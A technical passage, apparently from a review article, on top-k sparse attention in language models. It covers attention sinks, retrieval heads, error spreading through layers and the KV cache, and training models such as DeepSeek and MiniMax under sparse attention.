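Periods and line breaks can become sinks in a similar way. Sinks often form through extremely large activations, but they can also form without them. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained almost as common, at 44.7 per cent on the paper's measure compared with 46.0 per cent without the extra step.

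In Llama 2 7B, the large numbers first appear in the second layer's feed-forward part, after attention has run in both of the first two layers. If other models follow a similar sequence, this may help explain why attention is flatter in layer 0, but no experiment here tested that connection.

Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so they can't all be zero, even when no position holds useful information. The head can instead place nearly all its weight on a sink, a position whose value vector is small, and so add little to the output. The head is then dormant on that input, but may be active on another.

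The formulas for deletion and renormalisation show how top-k should affect such a head. Suppose the sink receives 95 per cent of the attention and has a value of 0, while the other keys have an average value of 1.

| Keys kept | Output with deletion | Output with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the sink | 0 | 0 |
| All except the sink | 0.05 | 1 |

When a head attends mostly to a sink token, the sink has the highest score, so the head keeps it even at k = 1 and its output hardly changes. Removing the sink also has little effect if the other weights stay the same. But if the other weights are renormalised to sum to 1, a head that gave the sink 95% of its attention produces an output 20 times as large, so a nearly inactive head now adds a full-sized vector to the residual stream.

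An exact top-k rule keeps a sink that has the highest score, but selecting keys by position or using a set chosen for other heads can remove it. According to *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, the StreamingLLM method reduces the damage from sliding windows by also keeping the first tokens. This fits the calculation, but it is evidence about sliding windows rather than top-k selection. No study discussed here removed only the sinks from a top-k selection and compared the two ways of handling the remaining weights, so the table's last row is a prediction.

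A sink also takes up one of the k places, so with k = 16, a head with one sink has 15 left for other tokens. But keeping the sink helps preserve the balance between it and ordinary tokens when the weights are renormalised. In the earlier example, where the sink has a weight of 0.6 and the next two keys have 0.2 and 0.1, the dense head gives ordinary tokens 0.4 of its attention. With k = 2, keeping the sink and the next key gives ordinary tokens 0.25, while keeping the two ordinary keys instead gives them 1.0.

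A sink can account for most of the retained attention mass, so the finding that 256 keys hold nearly all the attention mass may partly reflect how common sinks are. Deshmukh and colleagues did not report the mass with sinks excluded.

### How far heads agree on which tokens matter

The plain top-k rule selects keys separately for each head, but the selections often overlap. In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much of one head's attention fell on the 1,024 tokens that another head attended to most, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The share was very high in most layers but low in the first layer, where attention was dense. A single ranking of tokens, averaged over all heads, also fitted individual heads well. The heads differed mainly in how far down the ranking they spread their attention.

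A sparse method built on this finding uses one averaged head to rank blocks of tokens for all 32 heads in a layer, and each head then keeps a different number of blocks from that ranking. On RULER, the method skipped 69 per cent of the attention computation and scored 90.2 on average, compared with 89.5 for full attention. It used sparse attention only while the model processed the prompt, with a budget of at least 2,048 tokens.

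Agreement between heads is weaker evidence when their sets of top tokens are large. The top 1,024 tokens are about an eighth of an 8,000-token text. If two heads share a sink that holds 60 per cent of their attention, the sink alone brings the measured coverage to 60 per cent. With k = 16, heads could agree on the sink and a few recent words but choose different tokens for the rest.

In *Less Is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found large overlaps between heads while Qwen3-8B solved competition mathematics problems. After 20,000 generated tokens, the top 4,000 tokens were often the same across all 32 heads of a layer. Their method therefore gives every head the same set of tokens and reserves a quarter of the places for the most recent ones. It matched full attention on one set of problems with up to 87.5 per cent sparsity.

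Deshmukh and colleagues, by contrast, find the top keys in a few layers and reuse them in the layers that follow. This works because nearby layers attend to similar tokens. For most pairs of nearby layers, the earlier layer's top 256 keys captured over 98 per cent as much of the later layer's attention as the later layer's own top 256 did. They measured this using attention averaged over all the heads in each layer.

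Reusing keys from an earlier layer worked worst when heads were matched by number, since head 5 in one layer has no particular relation to head 5 in the next. Using one shared set of keys for all heads worked better. Matching each head with the most similar head in the earlier layer was the most reliable method, especially with few keys.

The two sets of results are compatible if heads have many important tokens in common but also some of their own. A shared set of thousands of tokens can include both kinds, but when k is small, the tokens that matter to only one head are dropped first.

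Yang and colleagues argue that selecting keys separately for each head can pick up noise specific to that head. This can matter when later layers reuse the selected keys, because a token that happened to score highly in one head may be useless in the next layer. The reuse problem doesn't arise under the plain rule, which selects keys again in every layer.

### Retrieval heads

Most heads attend mainly to nearby tokens, but a minority, called retrieval heads, regularly attend to related text far back in the context. *Full Attention Strikes Back* identifies them by placing the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document. It scores each head by the average share of attention that tokens in the later copy give to the earlier one. The ranking of heads was stable enough that one long text was sufficient.

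The method lets the 15 per cent of heads with the highest scores attend to the full context. The other heads can attend only to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. After about 600 training steps, the model performed almost as well as before.

The paper also reports a test of RazorAttention, an earlier method that uses no extra training, with the same 15 per cent of heads. The model's average score on the LongBench benchmark fell only from 53.8 to 53.0, but its score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, fell from 38.3 to 29.2. Long-range attention therefore matters little for many tasks but a great deal for some, and 15 per cent of heads did not cover all of it in the model without extra training.

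Even within a retrieval head, the number of keys needed depends on the query. When a query matched a single hidden sentence, two tokens held 96.6 per cent of the attention mass. When the query was the word "Galápagos" in a long passage about related subjects, the top 4,000 tokens held only about 75 per cent of the mass, and it took about 8,000 to reach 90 per cent. A head tested with k = 16 could therefore appear insensitive to the restriction on one text and badly affected on another.

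### What happens without the high-entropy heads

To test whether heads with widely spread attention matter, Chen and colleagues disabled them completely. In Qwen3-0.6B, they found four heads with normalised entropy above 0.5 on all 11 tasks and three with entropy below 0.06. The low-entropy heads attended mainly to sinks or nearby tokens, while the high-entropy heads gave more weight to relevant tokens scattered through the text. The table shows the model's scores with different groups disabled, including four comparison groups of three or four heads.

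| Task | All heads active | High-entropy heads disabled | Low-entropy heads disabled | Comparison groups disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 to 25.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 to 37.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 to 14.5 |
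| Finding one of several needles | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 to 84.0 |

Disabling four of the model's 448 heads removed most of its ability in mathematics and general knowledge. The effect on the two long-context tasks was much smaller and only slightly outside the range of the comparison groups. Disabling the low-entropy heads did little harm, as one would expect if they were often dormant, but there were only three of them.

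The damage from disabling the high-entropy heads could come from their depth rather than their entropy. Three of the four are in the first layer and the other is in the second, while the low-entropy heads are in layers 4, 25 and 28, counting from one. The experiment had no comparison group with several first-layer heads disabled.

Chen and colleagues say their comparison groups exclude the high-entropy heads, but one listed group includes the high-entropy head from the second layer. Disabling that group left the GSM8K score at 32 and lowered the MATH-500 score only from 27 to 24. The severe damage therefore seems to depend on the three first-layer heads. Disabling another group, which included a different first-layer head, also did little harm.

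High-entropy heads may not be important for every task. Chen and colleagues cite HIES, a pruning method that removed high-entropy heads while keeping performance stable, though it was tested only on simple sentiment classification.

Disabling a head removes everything it adds to the residual stream, whereas top-k leaves it with its k highest-scoring keys. The results therefore show that the model needs these heads, but don't establish whether it needs all their keys. Their performance with a small k probably depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled and how similar the values are, but no one has run the top-k test on these four heads.

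## How a restriction carries into later layers and later tokens

When a head loses some of its keys, its output changes, and every later layer uses the changed result. During text generation the change also reaches later tokens, because the model stores keys and values and reads them again at each step. A small error in one head can therefore fade, persist or grow over a long answer.

### From layer to layer

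A changed head output spreads through the model in four steps:

1. The head adds a slightly different vector to the residual stream at its position.
2. The next layer computes that position's query, key and value from the altered stream.
3. The altered query gives every key a new score, and later queries score the altered key differently.
4. If a key's score crosses the cut-off, the top-k rule keeps a different set.

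Mudarisov and colleagues select keys at each layer from the residual stream, which earlier layers' restrictions have already altered, so their whole-model results include all four steps. But their formulas for the error in one head hold only when the head's inputs stay fixed.

A three-token text, with k = 2 and renormalised weights, shows how the kept set can change. The first two positions attend to at most two keys, so none are dropped. At the third position, a first-layer head has weights of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 and values of 1, 1 and −0.5, so its dense output is 0.94. Dropping the third key raises the output to 1, an error of 0.06.

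A second-layer head at the same position has the query (1, h), where h is the first head's output. Its keys are (2, 0), (0.97, 0) and (0, 1), and its values are 0, 1 and −1. For simplicity, the scores are plain dot products, and h affects only the query.

| First-layer output h | Scores of keys 1, 2 and 3 | Keys kept | Second-layer output, dense | Second-layer output, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
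| 0.94 (dense) | 2, 0.97, 0.94 | 1 and 2 | 0.006 | 0.263 |
| 1 (restricted) | 2, 0.97, 1 | 1 and 3 | −0.006 | −0.269 |

The first-layer error swaps the order of the second- and third-ranked keys. It moves the dense second-layer output by about 0.012 and the top-k output by 0.53, over 40 times as far.

As h rises past 0.97, where keys 2 and 3 tie, the head switches from keeping key 2 to keeping key 3, and its output jumps from 0.263 to −0.263 however small the step. Dense attention changes smoothly there because it always uses both keys. A fixed rule for ties doesn't remove the jump. *HyScale* (2026), a system for training sparse attention, keeps the earliest of the tied keys, which guarantees the same selection only when two runs have identical inputs.

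The jump equals the rescaled weight of the swapped key times the distance between the two values, here 0.263 × 2. When a query keeps hundreds of keys, the key at the cut-off usually has very little weight. If its weight were 0.0005, the same swap would move the output by only 0.001.

Models can tolerate some wrong keys. Xiu and colleagues let each head read 2,048 keys in contexts of 128,000 tokens and varied how many of those keys were in the true top 2,048. Benchmark scores rose with the share of correct keys but levelled off before it reached 100 per cent.

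### From token to token

During generation, a model caches each position's keys and values at every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The first layer's entries come directly from the token vectors, so top-k can't alter them while the text stays the same. In later layers, a restricted position's entries come from an altered residual stream, and the error passes to every later token that attends to them. Switching back to dense attention lets new tokens attend to every position, but it doesn't repair the altered keys and values already in the cache.

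The restriction can also change which token the model picks. The text is then different, and even a fully dense model would continue from the new token.

### Restricting the prompt, the answer or both

A model first processes the prompt and then generates an answer, and researchers can restrict either stage.

| Restricted stage | State of the cache | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Prompt entries altered, and answer entries computed from them | Damage from processing the prompt |
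| Answer only | Prompt entries intact, answer entries altered | Damage from generating the answer |
| Both | Entries altered throughout | The combined effect |

Restricting attention while the model processes the prompt can severely reduce accuracy, even if the answer is then generated with dense attention. In *Δ Attention*, Willette, Lee and Hwang (2025) let each prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent 2,048, but let the answering tokens attend to the whole prompt. On a RULER task that requires the model to look up one of many random identifiers in a 131,000-token context, accuracy fell from 62 per cent to zero, even though each identifier and its value fitted within the window.

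Willette and colleagues found that the last prompt queries no longer ranked keys as they did in the dense model. To reduce this difference, they compute dense attention for every 64th query and apply the resulting correction to the queries that follow. This raised accuracy on the task to 44 per cent and brought the rankings in the lower layers much closer to the dense ones, but the improvement in rankings had faded by about layer 10.

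Such damage can be hard to see in the average loss. On questions about whole books, a restriction of the same kind raised the loss by only about 0.06 nats. The damage also depends on how keys are selected. With 131,000 tokens, the average RULER score was 73.2 with dense attention, 68.1 with HiP, which chooses blocks of keys by their content, and 27.5 with the window. The window's low score therefore doesn't show that exact top-k would fail in the same way.

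Many favourable results come from experiments that restrict attention only while the model generates its answer. *SAS* (2026), which learns to rank blocks of context, leaves prompt processing unchanged, as do the million-token tests in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) restricts attention in both stages, but each prompt query can still attend to all earlier tokens in its own chunk.

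An answer-only test with a short answer leaves little time for errors to build up in the cache. *Rectified Sparse Attention* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this build-up by scoring the last 32 tokens of long book passages and varying how much of the preceding text the model had processed with sparse attention. Accuracy was clearly lower when the model used sparse attention for the whole passage. When it used sparse attention for only the last 32 tokens, accuracy almost matched that of a model that read a fully dense cache and used sparse attention only for the current token.

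The same team then refreshed the cache during generation, using dense attention to recompute the entries of the latest 32 tokens. On five sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 per cent with dense attention, 57.7 with sparse attention and 60.5 with refreshing. Keeping the first two layers dense instead didn't recover the lost accuracy, with an average of 57.4.

### Separating new errors from old ones

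*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (Guan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local error, which comes from restricting the current token's attention, from inherited error, which comes from keys and values that the model computed under earlier restrictions.

They chose where to intervene by the entropy of the dense model's next-token probabilities, which measures uncertainty about the next token, not how widely a head spreads its attention. Their main threshold was 0.5 nats, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. About 15 per cent of steps reached it.

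Qwen3-8B solved problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with dense attention at all other steps. At each chosen step, the experiment went as follows:

1. Either keep the dense cache or recompute the keys and values of the answer so far under sparse attention.
2. Use either dense or sparse attention for the current step.
3. Sample the next token.
4. Discard any altered keys and values and continue from the dense cache.

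An intervention could therefore affect later steps only through the token it produced.

| History | Current step | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 82.5% | 4,953 |
| Dense | Sparse | 81.3% | 5,161 |
| Sparse | Dense | 74.5% | about 6,200 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 71.7% | 6,360 |

Inherited error alone caused a drop of 8.0 percentage points, and local error alone caused a drop of 1.2. This doesn't mean that an old error does more harm than a new one of the same size, because a sparse history contains the effects of up to thousands of restricted queries, while a sparse current step involves one token.

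As a control, Guan and colleagues used sparse history and a sparse current step at randomly chosen steps, at nearly the same rate.

| Entropy threshold | Share of steps | Accuracy, high-entropy steps | Accuracy, random steps | Length, high-entropy steps | Length, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 5,478 | 5,015 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 76.0% | 82.8% | 5,924 | 5,130 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 6,360 | 5,261 |
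| 0.2 | 24% | 64.7% | 79.4% | 6,909 | 5,465 |

Where the restricted steps fall therefore matters more than how many there are. A small disturbance rarely changes which token is chosen when one token has nearly all the probability, but when several are plausible, it can change the choice and lead to a different answer. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from unfinished answers, since the share that reached the 12,288-token limit rose from 8.1 to 22.5 per cent at the 0.5 threshold.

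On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the interventions mainly affected answer length. Dense attention averaged 9,825 tokens per answer, with 61.6 per cent accuracy. Interventions at high-entropy steps averaged 12,508 tokens (27 per cent longer), with 60.1 per cent accuracy, and random interventions averaged 10,226 tokens (4 per cent longer), with 62.1 per cent accuracy. The accuracy differences amount to a few questions in a single run.

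These experiments used Quest, which selects pages of 64 tokens by estimating the highest score in each page. A budget of 448 tokens meant seven pages per head, so some of the error may come from coarse selection rather than from the number of keys.

### Longer answers and repeated checking

The effects are larger when the restriction lasts for the whole answer. Using Quest at every generation step, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.3 to 67.0 per cent and lengthened its average answer from 5,413 to 13,274 tokens. Refreshing the cache whenever the sparse model's next-token entropy reached 0.5, with at least eight tokens between refreshes, raised accuracy to 83.9 per cent and cut the average length to 6,932 tokens.

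Guan and colleagues tested the two halves of this repair separately on the first 100 problems, with a limit of 12,288 tokens. The full repair gave 81.0 per cent. Refreshing only the history gave 77.5 per cent, and making only the current step dense gave 74.0 per cent. Inherited error was again the larger problem, but by a smaller margin than in the experiment with a mostly dense model.

On one problem, the smaller Qwen3-4B reached the correct result within 1,600 tokens under Quest, then repeated its checks until it ran out of space. With refreshing, it finished after 4,841 tokens. *Lil* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour with five sparse methods, whose answers were up to 90 per cent longer than those from dense attention. The models repeated earlier content when budgets were small, and with larger budgets they often found the answer early but kept verifying it. The longer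 texts compressed more easily, which indicates that much of the extra length was repetition.

Keeping more keys prevents much of this damage. On 87 MATH-500 problems that needed long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 9.2 per cent with a budget of 448 tokens, 64.4 per cent with 1,024 and 72.4 per cent with 2,048. Going up to 4,096 brought no further gain. Dense attention scored 75.9 per cent.

### Small restrictions in the last layers

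Mirzanejad's tests with 128 and 256 keys show much smaller effects. They restricted only the last three softmax layers, and only during generation. The models processed the prompt with dense attention, so the restriction could change cache entries only for generated tokens, and only in layers after the first restricted one. Most of the cache therefore stayed close to its dense state.

Keeping the most recent tokens was far worse than keeping the highest-scoring ones, but in some models much of the damage came from losing the attention sink. In SmolLM2, with k = 128, reserving places for the first tokens lowered the divergence from 0.179 to 0.043. In Qwen3.5-4B it fell only from 0.259 to 0.247, which suggests that the model's output also depended on other distant tokens.

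When each query kept 128 keys, nearly all the continuations of up to 24 tokens matched the dense model's, but none of the restricted model's continuations exactly matched a reference answer. The test shows that the opening of an answer is stable, but it doesn't show whether a long chain of reasoning would stay correct.

The total divergence over an answer is the sum of the divergences at each step of the dense model's text, with the restricted model reading the cache it would have built by then. Mirzanejad cautions that separate one-step tests don't replace this sum, so the per-token divergence from such a test can't simply be multiplied by the answer's length.

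### What a bound on one head's error can predict

Let x be the input that a layer receives in the dense model and x′ the altered input. The layer's total error splits exactly into two parts:

sparse(x′) − dense(x) = [sparse(x′) − dense(x′)] + [dense(x′) − dense(x)]

The first bracket is the local error, which the discarded mass and the values determine. The second is the inherited error, which depends on how much the layer's output changes when its input changes. In the two-layer example, the local part is −0.263 and the inherited part is −0.012. The swap appears in the local part because the altered input changed which key the head dropped.

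Suppose each layer adds a local error of at most ε and multiplies the error it receives by at most g. After 32 layers, the total error is at most 32ε if g is 1, about 10ε if g is 0.9, and about 200ε if g is 1.1. Bounds on single heads help determine ε but don't give g.

*Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (Li, 2026) samples keys in proportion to their attention weights until each head's error is below a target, with a chosen probability of failure. The guarantee covers every head and every generated token, but it applies to the inputs the head actually receives, which earlier steps may already have altered. In Llama-3.1-8B, a target of 10 per cent of the typical value vector's length allows the median head an error of 36 per cent of its output's length.

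The method's task scores stayed within one percentage point of dense attention's. The best methods without guarantees scored just as well when they read the same amount of data, although their largest head errors were at least 4.9 times as large. Rare large errors in single heads therefore did little measurable harm in those tests. Guan and colleagues, however, found that errors that had built up in the cache did a great deal of harm.

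A bound on one head's error can show that the head's output will barely change for given inputs. If the resulting change in the next-token distribution is also small compared with the top token's lead, the most probable next token stays the same. We can't tell from the bound whether the error will alter an uncertain choice hundreds of tokens later, or whether the model will keep checking an answer it has already found. Those effects depend on the later layers, the accumulated cache and the text, so measuring them requires generating whole answers under the restriction and recording their accuracy and length.

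## What models learn when trained under the restriction

A model can adapt to the limit of k keys if the limit applies during training, rather than only afterward. It might give higher scores to the keys it needs, store information at fewer positions, or gather it over several layers. Models trained this way perform about as well as dense ones on benchmarks, but researchers know much less about which of these changes occur inside them.

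### Gradients through a hard choice

Training adjusts a model's parameters by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the loss. In a head that keeps a set S of keys and renormalises, raising the score of a kept key i changes the output z_S at the rate

∂z_S/∂sᵢ = wᵢ(vᵢ − z_S)

where wᵢ is the key's weight after rescaling. For a dropped key the rate is zero, because a slightly higher score still leaves it outside the set.

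Suppose the four positions in the example row have values 0, 1, 3 and 0, and raising the head's output would lower the model's loss.

| Position | Value | Dense weight | Effect of raising the score, dense | Effect of raising the score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.42 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0 |

Dense training would raise position 3's score the most, since its value is the most useful. With k = 2, position 3 gets no gradient, and training shifts weight from position 1 to position 2 instead. Position 3 can still enter the top 2 later. Training keeps lowering position 1's score, which may fall below position 3's. All positions also share the same query and key matrices, so an update prompted by another query can change the ranking here.

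Under the plain rule, the attention scores both choose the keys and weight them, so learning to predict the next token also improves the choice. Large production models often choose keys with a separate, smaller scorer because it takes less compute to run over a long text. The scorer only supplies a list of positions, and *LatentIndex* (2026) notes that the language-modelling gradient doesn't pass through that list. The scorer therefore needs its own training target, usually the main model's attention weights.

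### DeepSeek's scorer

The scorer in *DeepSeek-V3.2* has several small heads. Each one computes a dot product between a query for the current token t and a key for an earlier token s, and sets negative results to zero. The token's score is a weighted sum over these heads:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s))

The weights wⱼ depend on the current token. The main attention then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek started from a dense model that could already handle 128,000 tokens, and added the scorer in two stages:

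1. In the warm-up, the main model kept dense attention and its parameters stayed fixed. DeepSeek added up the attention weights of all heads for each query, rescaled the total to sum to one, and trained the scorer to match it by minimising the KL divergence. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. In the sparse stage, the main model read only the selected tokens, and all parameters could change. The main model learned only from next-token prediction, and the scorer only from the KL divergence. This took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens.

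In the second stage, the KL divergence covers only the selected tokens, so it doesn't penalize the scorer for leaving out an important one. Suppose the main model would give four tokens weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the scorer selects the first and third. Within that pair, the target weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A scorer that assigns exactly those weights has zero loss, even though it left out the token with weight 0.3. The warm-up loss would have penalized this mistake because it covered every token.

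Adding up attention across the heads also gives little weight to tokens that matter to only one of them. In a layer with 64 heads, a token that gets all of one head's attention and none from the others makes up only 1.6 per cent of the target.

Xiu and colleagues compared the tokens the scorer selected with those the main model's heads would have ranked highest. The overlap averaged about 60 per cent on long-context tasks, so the 2,048 selected tokens are far from an exact top-k set. But the overlap is a count of tokens rather than a measure of attention mass, and the missed tokens may have had little weight. The main model's scores for unselected tokens may also have drifted during sparse training, because they no longer affected its output.

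DeepSeek bases its claim that the sparse model matches its dense predecessor on similar results in standard tests and close ratings in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers. The sparse model also scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent long-context test. However, it was trained on 944 billion more tokens, and that extra training could hide a loss from the restriction.

### A matched comparison at MiniMax

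*MiniMax Sparse Attention* gives a better-controlled comparison of three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used dense attention throughout. Another became sparse after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third was dense for 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to sparse attention, also with a 40-billion-token warm-up. In the sparse versions, each query attends to 16 blocks of 128 tokens. The scorer selects blocks separately for each of four groups of 16 heads, so a token's importance to one head is diluted less than in DeepSeek's design.

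| Test | Dense | Sparse almost from the start | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Long context (RULER, 32,000 tokens) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The dense model and the early sparse model had almost identical training losses throughout. MiniMax's team suggests that early sparse training lets a model adapt its internal representations to the restriction. The scores are consistent with that explanation but don't test it. Each version also had just one large run, so differences of a few points could be chance.

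The word-counting results are more surprising, because a head with a small k can't compute an exact proportion. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 45.0 on RULER's word-frequency tasks at 128,000 tokens, compared with 46.4 for the dense model, even though each of the converted model's queries attended to at most 1.6 per cent of the context. The converted model may have learned to combine partial counts over several layers, but the scores aren't enough to tell, and neither model counts well at this length.

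In smaller experiments with a 10-billion-parameter model, MiniMax found that performance depended heavily on the scorer's training signal. The team first gave the scorer its own output, added to the layer's result, so that the prediction loss could train it. When this loss was the scorer's only training signal, the model did well on short texts but poorly at long-range retrieval. Using only the KL target improved retrieval but hurt performance on short texts. Using both worked best. Once the team added a dense warm-up, the extra output no longer made a consistent difference, so they removed it.

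The warm-up helps because attention changes quickly at the start of training. Attention entropy fell steeply in the first few hundred steps and then partly recovered. A scorer that starts with nearly random choices would have to learn attention patterns that are still changing, while its bad choices would keep useful tokens from the main model.

The choice of keys still matters when a model is trained under a restriction. MiniMax also trained a model whose queries could attend only to the first block and a window of recent tokens, with the same total budget. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed higher than that of the content-based version throughout training.

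### Sinks that no rule required

MiniMax's early design always kept the first block, where attention sinks usually form. After MiniMax dropped this rule, the scorer still selected that block with high probability in all layers and heads. In the two layers for which MiniMax plotted attention, every head put a substantial share of its attention on the first token. Most benchmark scores barely changed without the rule, though RULER at 32,000 tokens fell from 65.8 to 61.5.

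A model trained with a small k still uses some of its k keys for an attention sink, because its attention weights must sum to one, as in a dense model.

A learnable sink gives the head another place to put attention it doesn't need. Each head gets one extra learned number, z′, and the softmax includes its exponential in the denominator:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) + exp(z′))

If the two kept keys have exponentials of 4 and 3 and the learned sink has 7, the keys get weights of 0.29 and 0.21. These sum to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 adds nothing to the output. Deletion also leaves weights that sum to less than one, but the missing amount is the weight the dropped keys had. The learned sink instead adds the same term to the denominator for every query in the head.

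When MiniMax added a learned sink, it took over most of the sink attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity didn't improve consistently, so MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design. *DeepSeek-V4* includes one in every head that reads compressed tokens. The two designs differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show which models need a learned sink.

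### Fine-tuning Llama with exact top-k

Xiu and colleagues tested the plain rule, in which each head's own scores select its keys. They started with a long-context version of Llama-3-8B that had not yet gone through the final stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. They ran that stage with the same data as the original developers, but let each query attend to only 1 per cent of the keys, or about 80 keys for a text of 8,000 tokens.

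Fine-tuning can change a model for reasons unrelated to sparsity, so using the same data matters. In *SpargeAttention2*, a video generator got worse after fine-tuning on new data even though it kept full attention. Its score on one measure, based on questions about the videos, fell from 81.3 to 75.5.

When both Llama models generated answers under top-k, the one trained with the restriction did better on the 8,000-token version of HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. The paper plots accuracy against the fraction of keys retained and calls the improvement significant, but its text doesn't say how large the gain is at any fraction.

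Xiu and colleagues expected the fine-tuned model to have lower attention entropy, since top-k loses less when a few keys hold most of the weight. They compared the two models' entropy on each task, varying the heads included (all or only retrieval heads), the summary statistic (mean, median, minimum or maximum), the stage (prompt processing or generation) and the number of tokens (1, 5 or 10). The fine-tuned model's entropy was lower in most comparisons. Because each figure summarises many heads, the result doesn't show whether most heads changed a little or a few changed a lot.

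*SpargeAttention2* reports a similar change in the video generator. In one example, the model could keep 60 per cent of the attention mass with 51.3 per cent of the weights dropped before sparse fine-tuning, and with 56.9 per cent dropped afterwards. With the same number of weights kept, the relative output error fell from 0.49 to 0.41.

The training objective doesn't directly lower the entropy. With renormalisation, the dropped keys' scores don't affect the output, so the loss doesn't penalise discarding a large attention mass. Adding the same amount to every kept score would reduce the discarded mass without changing the loss. The lower entropy must therefore come from other changes, such as larger differences between the scores of useful and useless keys.

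### Sharper weights or a different computation

Lower entropy can mean that a head gives more weight to the keys it already favoured, or that it now attends to different ones. The example row shows why entropy can't distinguish these cases.

| Change | Weights at positions 1 to 4 | Entropy | Share at positions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| All scores doubled | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
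| All scores doubled and their order reversed | 0.03, 0.13, 0.30, 0.53 | 1.08 | 0.17 |

Doubling the scores sharpens the weights but keeps their order, so a top-k rule selects the same keys as before. In the last row, most of the head's weight is on position 4, but its entropy has fallen by exactly the same amount.

One way to tell these cases apart is to give the original and fine-tuned heads the same inputs and compare their attention weights. If fine-tuning only sharpened the head, the logarithm of the ratio between two keys' weights will have grown by the same factor for every pair of keys. The inputs must match because changes in earlier layers would otherwise alter the weights too.

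Another test takes less compute and needs no fine-tuned model. Researchers could multiply each head's scores in the original model by a constant, chosen using a small sample of text, and then apply top-k. If this recovered most of the benefit of fine-tuning, sharpening would be a sufficient explanation. Copying only the fine-tuned query and key matrices into the original model would also help, because fine-tuning can change what information a head takes from a position without changing which positions it attends to.

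Xiu and colleagues report entropy and task scores but none of these comparisons, so their results don't show whether the fine-tuned model solves the tasks in a new way.

Simpler attention can be a sign of damage. In MiniMax's early experiments, the gradient from the scorer's KL loss also reached the rest of the model. Large gradients sometimes made training diverge, and in stable runs the scores on general benchmarks slowly declined. The team's explanation is that the model reduced the KL loss by simplifying its attention, which made it easier for the scorer to imitate. Blocking this gradient stopped the decline, and DeepSeek also blocks it. Llama's fall in entropy must have another cause, because exact top-k doesn't train a scorer to imitate the model's attention.

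### Converting a dense model in a few hundred steps

If a dense model had to learn a new way of solving tasks, one would expect the conversion to take a lot of training. The method in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, in which only 15 per cent of the heads keep long-range access, takes about 600 steps. The conversion has two stages:

1. The model's own parameters stay fixed while each long-range head learns a small projection that reduces its queries and keys to 16 numbers. The training target is the head's dense attention. The short vectors then find over 90 per cent of the relevant tokens.
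2. The whole model switches to sparse attention and learns to reproduce the dense model's probabilities for the ten most likely next tokens. This takes about a million training targets.

DeepSeek's sparse stage processed 944 billion tokens, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts targets and the other counts all the text. The converted model and the dense model both scored 86.7 per cent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions.

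That result came from a top-p rule with p = 0.9. With a fixed limit of 4,096 tokens, the score fell to 80.0 per cent on both competitions. The effect was uneven on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, where the chemistry score fell from 88.0 to 51.4 while physics was almost unchanged at 90.6. The prompts in these tests were short, so the models mostly attended to their own reasoning, which averaged about 10,000 tokens on MMLU-Pro.

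The short conversion suggests that the dense model already had most of what it needed, and the second stage directly rewards matching the dense model's outputs. Neither proves that the internal computation stayed the same, because different computations can produce the same probabilities. The test is also limited because the long-range heads still use dense attention while the model processes the prompt.

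### Exact zeros without a fixed k

Entmax is an alternative to softmax that can give keys a weight of exactly zero. Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, write it as

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

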